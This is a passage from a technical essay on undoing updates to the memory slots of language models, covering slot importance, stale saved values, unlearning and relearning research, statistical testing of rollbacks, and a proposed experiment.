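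The cause is how these models treat the first token of a text. The few critical experts put very large numbers into that token's hidden state, and later tokens then attend heavily to it, even when it means little. Su and colleagues found that the models depend on this attention pattern. When they removed the three Qwen experts, attention to the first token fell by about 90%. The same experts were critical in every data set they tried.

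Experts are much larger than slots, so these results are only analogies. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has at most about 4.9 million weights (30 billion divided by 6,144), thousands of times as many as a slot with 1,024 numbers. Removing an expert deletes many unrelated things at once. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) traces specialisation to individual neurons within and across experts. Six models retained 90% to 98% of their original performance on average with only the 75% of neurons that mattered most across subjects. With 50%, they retained 44% to 88%.

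Removing a few particular units can break a model that survives losing the same number chosen at random. So a developer who zeroes 500 random slots and sees no damage has not shown that the 500 slots changed by a particular update are safe to zero.

### A busy slot is not always an important one

Resetting a frequently read slot can affect many tokens, but the number of reads doesn't show how much each one matters. Zeroing slot $i$ changes the layer's output for a token by $-s_i v_i$, so the effect depends on the weight of the read and the size of the value. Whether the answer changes also depends on how much higher the right token scored than the next-best token before the reset.

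Suppose 1,000 tokens each read slot P with a weight of 0.001, and one token reads slot Q with a weight of 0.6. For each token, the right answer leads the runner-up by 2. The memory layer contributes 5 to that lead, divided among the slots in proportion to their weights. Zeroing P lowers each of the 1,000 leads by 0.005, so no answer changes. Zeroing Q lowers one lead by 3, which makes that answer wrong. Yet P has 1,000 times as many reads as Q and a higher total weight, 1.0 compared with 0.6.

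Sharing therefore doesn't always make a reset dangerous. But an update changes many slots, and if one token reads several of those slots, the small losses add up. If the zeroed slots accounted for a quarter of the weight in every read, the average lead in this example would fall by 1.25. Answers with a lead of 2 would survive that drop, but those with a lead below 1.25 would not.

The experiments on removal give a mixed picture of how well read counts predict damage:

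- In the image classifier, read counts worked well enough to find the pairs to delete. On one data set of celebrity faces, though, blocking the 50,000 most-selected pairs lowered accuracy on the forgotten person from 94% to 41%, and blocking the next 5,000 lowered it to 13%. Shah and colleagues suggest that some less frequently selected pairs held a lot of information. The drop could also be a threshold effect, because an answer changes only once enough of its support has gone.
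- *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) compares ways to choose which experts to remove. Removing 10% of experts by how often the model used them left an average score of 46.6 over eight tests. Four other rankings left between 47.7 and 49.0. Frequency was a slightly worse guide overall, although it gave the best result on one of the eight tests.
- Su and colleagues found their critical experts by the size of the output. The first token gives these experts very high scores, while later tokens spread their scores more evenly. In a text of 2,000 tokens, the read that matters most is thus one of 2,000, and a total count would hardly register it.

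If the first token of every sequence selected the same slot, 100% of sequences would read that slot. This is another reason to record both the number of sequences that read each slot and the total number of reads.

| Quantity | Who has measured it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reads | Lin and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, for slots | The weight of each read and the size of the value |
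| Total or average weight | Lample and colleagues, for slots; Wang and colleagues, for experts | The size of the value, and whether the weight is spread thinly |
| Size of the output | Su and colleagues, for experts | Whether the output changes any answer |
| Loss of accuracy after removal | Su and colleagues, for experts; Shah and colleagues, for an image classifier's key-value pairs; *Let the Gate Decide*, for whole n-gram tables | Damage to anything outside the tests |

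None of these studies measured how much accuracy a language model loses from zeroing individual shared slots. The experiment would take fairly little compute, since it needs no training. A developer could zero small groups of the most-read slots, of random slots, and of the slots with the largest product of weight and value, then compare the losses in accuracy.

### When the saved value is out of date

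A developer with a log can restore the slots instead of zeroing them, but restoring even a correct copy of an old value can also cause damage. The value fits the backbone as it was when the developer saved the copy. If the backbone has since changed for good reasons, the same value may produce a different output.

Suppose a gate of 1.0 multiplies a slot of 2.0 to give an output of 2.0, which the model needs for something it learned in pretraining. The developer saves the slot's value and makes an update. Later, a round of training on all the weights changes the gate to 0.5 and the slot to 4.0. The output is still 2.0, so every test of the old knowledge gives the same result as before. If the developer now undoes the update by restoring the slot to 2.0, the output falls to 1.0, half of what the old knowledge needs, even though the saved value was exact.

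(The example leaves out the update's own change to the slot, which could be tiny.)

Subtracting the update's change does much less damage here. Suppose the update raised the slot from 2.0 to 2.2, and later training kept the output at 2.2 with a gate of 0.5 and a slot of 4.4. A clean rollback should return the output to 2.0.

| What the developer does | Slot | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
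| Restore the saved value | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Subtract the saved change | 4.2 | 2.1 | +0.1 |

With $g$ for the old gate and $g'$ for the new one, restoring gives an error of $(g'-g)\,v$ and subtracting gives one of $(g-g')\,\delta$. The first error grows with the whole old value $v$, and the second only with the change $\delta$ that the update made. This calculation assumes that the later training kept the output the same. If it also taught the model something new through this slot, restoring would erase that too, as it erases any later update to the same slot.

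Backbone changes of this kind are likely in practice. Wu recommends writing new knowledge only to the table, but still allows for an occasional offline step that moves stable knowledge into the backbone. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could be used for this step. It trains a model to answer without a document as it would with the document in its prompt, changing only the dense layers. After 50 successive factual edits to a 14-billion-parameter model, one version of the method recovered 88.9% of the improvement that the documents had given, and the model kept 99.8% of its original performance on other questions.

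Cortex has no slots, and its parts all changed or stayed fixed together. Its score of 99.8% would reassure a developer that the edits had done no harm, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone then put part of the model back to an earlier state.

Changes to the backbone can also alter which slots a layer with learned keys reads, even if the keys are frozen. Zhang and colleagues note the same problem with experts, where freezing the routing weights doesn't keep the routing constant. After an edit to an earlier dense layer, a question that used to select slot 7 might select slot 40. Restoring slot 40 would then affect that question, even though the question didn't use slot 40 when the developer saved it. A hashed table avoids this problem, but its gates still depend on the hidden state.

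The developer can't generally repair an old copy by rescaling it. In the example, multiplying the saved 2.0 by 1.0/0.5 gives the right value of 4.0, but real gates differ from token to token. If the gate had fallen from 1.0 to 0.5 for one input and from 1.0 to 0.8 for another, the correct slot value would be 4.0 for the first and 2.5 for the second, so no single value would work for both.

A safer procedure is to save a checksum of the backbone with each log of slot values, and to restore from the log only if the checksum matches. If it doesn't, the developer can restore the full model, including its slots, from just before the backbone changed, undo the update there, and repeat the backbone training. This requires saving a full copy of the model before each backbone change, but in Wu's design the backbone rarely changes.

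## How can one test whether a rollback worked?

To test a rollback, the developer compares the resulting model with the reference model, either the earlier checkpoint or the counterfactual model. Comparing the weights first makes sense because it needs no prompts. The developer can then compare the two models' answers about the removed fact, the older knowledge and the other updates.

### Comparing the weights

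The developer compares every weight in the rolled-back model with the copy saved before the update. What the comparison should show depends on the weight:

- Slots that the developer restored, and that no later update changed, should equal the saved copy bit for bit.
- Slots that later updates changed may differ. The log lists them.
- Everything else should be identical, including the backbone, the keys, the gates and every slot that doesn't appear in the log.

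A difference in the last group means that training changed weights the log doesn't cover, through leakage or the optimiser's momentum. The size of the difference is a poor guide to how much it matters, because one changed number in a gate affects every input, while a thousand changes in a slot the model rarely reads may not affect any of the test questions.

If the update was the latest one and no weight differs, the developer can stop testing. For an older update, comparing weights only confirms that the reset did what the developer intended, so the developer also has to test the model by asking it questions.

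### Asking about the removed fact

The developer should ask for the fact in several ways. For the name of the cat in *Rising Damp*, one could ask first in the words of the training text and then in new words. One could also reverse the question and ask, "Which sitcom had a cat called Vienna?", or test a consequence of the fact by asking, "Which capital city shares its name with the cat in *Rising Damp*?" *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) scores a model by its worst result over direct, indirect and reversed questions, so the model fails if any one of these forms still retrieves the fact.

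Only questions that the model answered correctly before the rollback are informative. If it never managed the reverse question, its failure afterwards means nothing.

The wording of the test questions can make a large difference. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two methods that train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Rewording the "forgotten" questions, or putting five examples before them, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. A memory layer adds another reason to vary the wording, because different wordings read different slots. If the developer reset only some of the slots that the update changed, one wording may fail to bring out what the model learned while another still reads a slot that the reset missed.

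The developer should also ask each question many times. In his study of deletion from a chat assistant's memory, Ramesh sampled 200 answers to each of 18 questions about six records and counted the questions for which at least one answer contained the exact phrase. The count was 18 when the record was present and still 18 when he told the model to forget it. After the edit, it fell to 3. The same 3 questions also produced the phrase in a model that had never stored the record, so those answers were guesses.

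Exact matching can also miss a disclosure. In one of Ramesh's examples, a model he had told to forget gave the answer in slightly different words in its first reply, and the exact phrase did not appear until the fifth.

Testing with invented facts makes a model less likely to pass by guessing. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted codes in chat histories. They drew the codes at random from about 5.6 billion possibilities, so a model that repeats one must have got it from its memory. Their agents stored text records and, in some versions, summaries of them. When the agents stored summaries of key facts, deleting only the original text left about 20% of the codes recoverable, roughly the same share as deleting nothing. Cleaning the summaries too reduced this to zero.

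In a memory layer, a later update that repeats the fact could be a copy of the same kind. A developer could plant a few random codes in each update and check for them after a rollback. But these codes have no paraphrases or consequences, so the test also needs ordinary facts.

### Why a general benchmark can miss the damage

Suppose 1% of the questions in a benchmark depend on the reset slots, and accuracy on those questions falls by 50 points. The total score falls by 0.5 points. If the model answers 25% of the questions correctly, as Gupta and colleagues' model did on TriviaQA, the sampling error on 1,000 questions is

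$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

or about 1.4 points. A serious loss on one subject is therefore well within the noise. If the developer tested the two models on separate random samples, each sample would need about 60,000 questions before a drop of 0.5 points reached two standard errors.

Giving the counterfactual model and the rolled-back model the same questions helps, because only the answers that differ affect the comparison. But the models' answers may also differ for harmless reasons. If 40 of 1,000 answers change in random directions, the net difference has a standard error of about 6 answers, or 0.6 points, which is still larger than the drop.

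It is much better to choose the test questions by the slots they read. Goyal and colleagues attach a short piece of code to the table of values that counts how often a batch reads each slot. With similar code, a developer could run a large pool of questions one at a time and add up the softmax weight each gives to the reset slots.

Suppose the developer picks the 200 questions with the most weight on those slots, and accuracy on them drops from 60% to 10%. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so a 50-point drop is easy to detect. It helps to restrict the pool to questions that the reference model answers correctly, since only those can reveal a loss of knowledge. Some of those correct answers will be lucky, though, so any other model would get fewer of the questions right. A control group of questions chosen in the same way shows how large this effect is.

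The best controls are questions that the model answers without reading any of the reset slots. By Wu's earlier argument, the reset can't change the model's output on these questions, so any change means that something other than those slots changed. If there are no such questions, the developer has to use the ones on which the model gives the reset slots the least weight.

If the counterfactual model is too expensive to build, the developer can compare the rolled-back model's old knowledge with that of two existing models, the checkpoint from before the update and the model just before the rollback. A drop relative to only the checkpoint proves little, because later updates may also have damaged that knowledge. If the rolled-back model does worse than both, the reset is the likely cause.

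### The other updates

The developer can use the log to find which later updates wrote to the same slots as the removed one, and these need the most testing. By the earlier estimate, the first fact in Lin and colleagues' trivia run shares slots with about 221 of the 999 later ones. The developer could ask the model about all of these and a sample of the rest. An average over all 999 facts would again make the damage hard to see, since losing five of them lowers the score by only half a percentage point.

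A small test may not rule out a modest loss, as Ramesh's results show. In 96 conversations, he asked about information that should have survived the deletion. The model gave a matching answer in 46 of them when the record was present, 46 after a rebuild without it, and 44 after the edit. The 95% interval for the difference between edit and rebuild ran from a loss of 6.3 percentage points to a gain of 2.1. He had not set a limit in advance for how large a loss would be acceptable, and he doesn't claim that the edit and the rebuild are equivalent. A developer should set that limit before testing and use enough questions to detect a loss of that size.

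A model may answer a question about another update wrongly even though it still holds the knowledge. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes research in which a network did badly on earlier tasks but still represented much of what it had learned, so retraining the output layers restored its performance fairly easily. If a few training steps restore a fact from a later update, the damage from the rollback is easy to repair.

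### Relearning tests

A relearning test can show whether the removed knowledge is gone. The developer trains the model briefly on some of the removed facts and checks whether the others return. Training on some facts can't teach the model the others, unless they follow from the ones it was shown, so any others that return must have been in the weights all along.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, worked this out as a general method. They used sets of facts that reveal nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated events. After making Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, forget the whole set, they retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. They measured the recovery rate:

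$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts from pretraining, all three methods tested had recovery rates above 88%, so most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

They also invented birthdays for made-up people and finetuned the model on them first. This is closer to a rollback, which removes knowledge that the model gained after its release. The recovery rate was still high for one method but below 35% for the other two. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is about what one would expect from a model that had really lost the birthdays.

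Later work mostly supports the view that unlearning methods hide knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 6-billion-parameter model to forget a set of abstracts and computer code. One of their methods reversed the training on these texts while penalising changes elsewhere. It lowered accuracy on the texts from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of finetuning on the same texts restored accuracy to about 77%. This is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's, because the finetuning may have taught the model the texts again. The survey *SoK* reports an attack that recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge using specially optimised prompts, without access to the weights.

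Some unlearning methods resist retraining better. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model forgot five topics and was then retrained on two of them. It answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000.

These numbers are hard to judge without a reference model. According to *SoK*, an attack that directly changes the numbers representing the prompt can be strong enough to produce facts the model has never seen. Several newer studies therefore compare the unlearned model with one trained without the removed data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that finetuning on harmless data should ideally bring back none of that data in the reference model, but often brings some back in an unlearned one. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) finds that its own method resists relearning better than several older ones but not as well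 as full retraining.

The result of a relearning test can depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) tested models that generate images. All the unlearned models relearned the removed class less readily than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but more readily on photographs of faces.

### What relearning shows after a slot reset

Exactly reversing the latest update makes the model identical to the reference, so a relearning test adds no information. The test is useful when the update may have changed weights outside the slots and the developer can't simply restore them.

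In the earlier example with one gate and one slot, the update left the gate at 1.2, so restoring the slot to 2.0 gave an output of 2.4, while the reference gives 2.0. Suppose the developer trains the slot towards an output of 3.0 again, and the model answers correctly once the output reaches 2.8. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, the reference closes 10% of the remaining gap per step and takes 16 steps. The rolled-back model takes only 8, because it starts closer and its larger gate lets it close 14.4% per step.

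Part of that advantage comes from the larger gate, which speeds up learning through any slot. With it, a new fact that starts 1.0 away from its target would take 11 steps. The developer should therefore also time how long the model takes to learn some facts that were in no update. Here the gate accounts for the drop from 16 steps to 11, and what remains of the removed fact in the model accounts for the drop from 11 to 8.

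Deeb and Roger expect their version of the test to miss knowledge if the model hides each fact in a separate place, because retraining then uncovers only the facts it trains on. This weakness matters a lot for slots, since a memory layer stores facts in partly separate slots by design. If a reset missed a few slots of each fact, retraining on some facts might not bring back the rest, and the test would wrongly suggest that they were gone. The comparison of weights would reveal the missed slots immediately.

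The test works better when the removed facts all depend on the same thing. Suppose a developer turned down a memory layer's output scale instead of resetting the slots. The model would stop giving the new facts, but a little training on a few of them could turn the scale back up and restore them all.

Ramesh ran a relearning test on his edited memory with up to 256 training steps on related data. He scaled the results so that 0 meant a model that had never stored the record and 1 meant a model that still had it. The edited model stayed near 0. The same scale would suit a rollback:

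$$R = \frac{a_{\text{rolled back}} - a_{\text{reference}}}{a_{\text{updated}} - a_{\text{reference}}}$$

where each $a$ is a model's accuracy on the removed facts after the same retraining. A negative value means that the rollback made the facts harder to learn than they should be, which is also a departure from the reference. The score is only meaningful if the updated model does much better than the reference. If the retraining teaches both of them the facts, the denominator is close to zero.

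### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have reset the trained memory slots of a language model and then measured what the reset removed and what it damaged. Lin and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues measure learning and forgetting but don't undo any updates. The closest results come from other kinds of memory.

*Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a model that adds facts to a single vector of 2,048 numbers as it reads. To erase a fact, a program recomputes what the fact's words added to the vector and subtracts it. With five facts in the text, accuracy on the erased fact fell from 82.5% to 4.3%, where chance is 3.8%, and accuracy on the other four was 84.1%. A rollback test should measure both. But this program can compute each fact's contribution from the text alone, whereas a change to a trained slot depends on what earlier updates left there.

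Two other systems keep removable entries outside the main model. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) stores each edit as a row beside a frozen language model, and deleting the row removes the edit. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) trains an image model with a separate memory entry for each training picture, and deleting the entry's key makes the model forget that picture. Neither system has several updates sharing a slot.

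The smallest experiment that would fill the gap could use Goyal and colleagues' open-source code, which adds memory layers to a half-billion-parameter model and runs on consumer hardware. Their version replaces the dense layers in three blocks and then retrains the memory on general instructions, so the slots hold something the model needs. But the slots would hold few of the model's old facts, so the experiment should first write 200 invented facts into them to serve as older knowledge.

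| What varies | Settings | What the earlier examples predict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic of the trained slots | Slots chosen by TF-IDF, or by raw read counts | Zeroing does more damage when the slots are busy |
| Number of later updates | 0, 10 or 100 | Restoring erases more of the later facts, and subtracting overshoots |
| Backbone | Frozen, or trained with the slots | Part of the removed fact survives every kind of slot reset |

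Each run would write one target fact and then the same 100 later facts, using plain gradient descent and 100 trainable slots per layer. If each layer has 16,384 slots, as in Gupta and colleagues' model, and the updates choose slots at random, 10 later updates would change about 6% of the target fact's slots and 100 would change about 46%. The overlap would be greater if the updates favored busy slots.

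The developer would repeat this for 50 target facts, saving the model after 0, 10 and 100 later updates. Restoring, subtracting and zeroing can all start from the same saved model, so comparing them takes no extra training. The reference is a run that skips the target fact. The later facts are the same for every target, so one reference run serves all 50.

The experiment covers four combinations of traffic and backbone. At one training step per fact, it takes 4 × (200 + 100 + 50 × 101) = 21,400 steps, fewer than two of Gupta and colleagues' medical runs. If each fact needs five steps, the experiment takes about as many steps as ten of those runs. The main remaining task is testing 1,800 rolled-back models on the target, the later facts and the older ones.

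With a frozen backbone and no later updates, restoring the old values has to reproduce the reference bit for bit, and if it doesn't, there is a mistake in the code. The results of the other tests are unknown, including whether zeroing a few hundred busy slots does enough damage to justify keeping a log, and how many later updates it takes before restoring the old values does more harm than leaving the fact in place.

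A table of 16,384 slots is very small, and the developer would have planted the old facts in it. A model like Lin and colleagues', which had its million slots throughout pretraining, would be a harder test because nobody has a list of what its slots hold.
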